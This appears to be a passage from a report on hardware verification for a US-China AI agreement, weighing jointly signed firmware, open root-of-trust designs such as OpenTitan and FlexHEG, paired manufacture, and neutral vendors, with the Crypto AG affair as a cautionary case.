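If the United States alone could sign the chip's firmware, it could sign firmware that copied Chinese weights, so China would have good reason to refuse. A better design would accept only firmware that both states had signed. Neither state could then change the firmware alone, though either could delay an urgent security update by refusing to sign it.

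Even with new approval keys, Hygon would still have any copies it had kept of the chips' attestation keys. To make those copies useless, the two states could have each chip generate a new attestation key while both sides watched, then jointly certify the new keys. This would also prevent Hygon from adding an invented key to the list.

This procedure would prevent the easiest forgeries, but it would still rely on Hygon's circuits. Hygon supplied both the read-only code that checks the two signatures and the random-number generator used to create the new key. A hidden function could accept a third signature, or generate a key that looks random but is predictable to Hygon. The procedure would also work only on chips designed to allow a change of keys. It would protect inspectors better against a vendor that China might pressure after the treaty took effect than against one that had prepared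 to cheat years earlier.

### Open designs

Both states could avoid depending on a vendor's secret design by using a public one. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, the component that checks a machine's software and protects its keys. Anyone can read the design, and a new owner can install its own software keys after manufacture, which makes it a natural starting point for the rule that both states must sign. But the states would still depend on the manufacturer, which sets the chip's original identity and signs its earliest replaceable software.

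FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would place a secure processor beside an AI accelerator to enforce agreed rules. Harack and colleagues regard it as more speculative than existing confidential computing. Its advantage is that neither state would have to trust the accelerator, so a Huawei or NVIDIA chip could do the heavy computation even though nobody could inspect it fully. The two states would concentrate on checking the smaller secure processor and its enclosure. They could publish the design and pay outsiders to look for flaws, which might uncover mistakes that both governments had missed.

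An open design doesn't guarantee that the chip in the machine matches it. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a function in a chip by changing only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Because they added no circuits and kept the same layout, even an electron microscope would be unlikely to find the change. Cankaya also notes that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft therefore recommends giving low priority to developing jointly trusted chips and having each side's devices check the other's.

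To combine the two approaches, the United States and China could each manufacture the same open design in its own factory and install the chips as a pair. A hidden function added by one factory would then affect only that factory's chip. But a mistake in the shared design would affect both, which is the case in which the company's chance of fooling the pair rose from 0.0025 towards 0.05. Two different designs that follow the same public specification would be safer, but the engineers would have to make sure that both always produced identical hashes.

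### A vendor from a neutral country

Using a device from a country that neither rival could direct would be simpler than any of these arrangements, but it is hard to tell whether a vendor is independent. The best-known example of this problem is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which valued its neutrality. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company and had it weaken the machines it sold to many customers so that the agencies could read their messages. The BND left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The public learned the full story only in February 2020, from the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF.

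Interviewing a vendor's staff might not reveal secret control to treaty inspectors, since most of Crypto AG's employees didn't know who owned it. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he didn't know about the secret ownership. The Soviet Union and China never bought the company's machines because they suspected it had links to the West. China would presumably be wary of a Swiss chip vendor today, and the United States might be just as wary of one in a country that depended heavily on Chinese trade.

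A modern chip company would also be harder to keep neutral than a maker of cipher machines. Its engineers would probably use American design software, and it might have to send its designs to a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. Each supplier gives someone another chance to interfere, even if the vendor's owners and employees are honest.

A neutral device is therefore safer alongside the two rivals' devices than in place of them. If the United States secretly controlled the vendor of a neutral device that was used alone, the United States could fabricate a Chinese violation with a probability of perhaps 0.9. If the American, Chinese and neutral devices all had to agree, the probability would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.04, because the United States would also have to subvert the Chinese device. The same holds if China controlled the neutral vendor and wanted to fake compliance. But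 requiring agreement protects only the accuracy of the records. A neutral device that held the model's weights could still leak them to whoever secretly controlled it.
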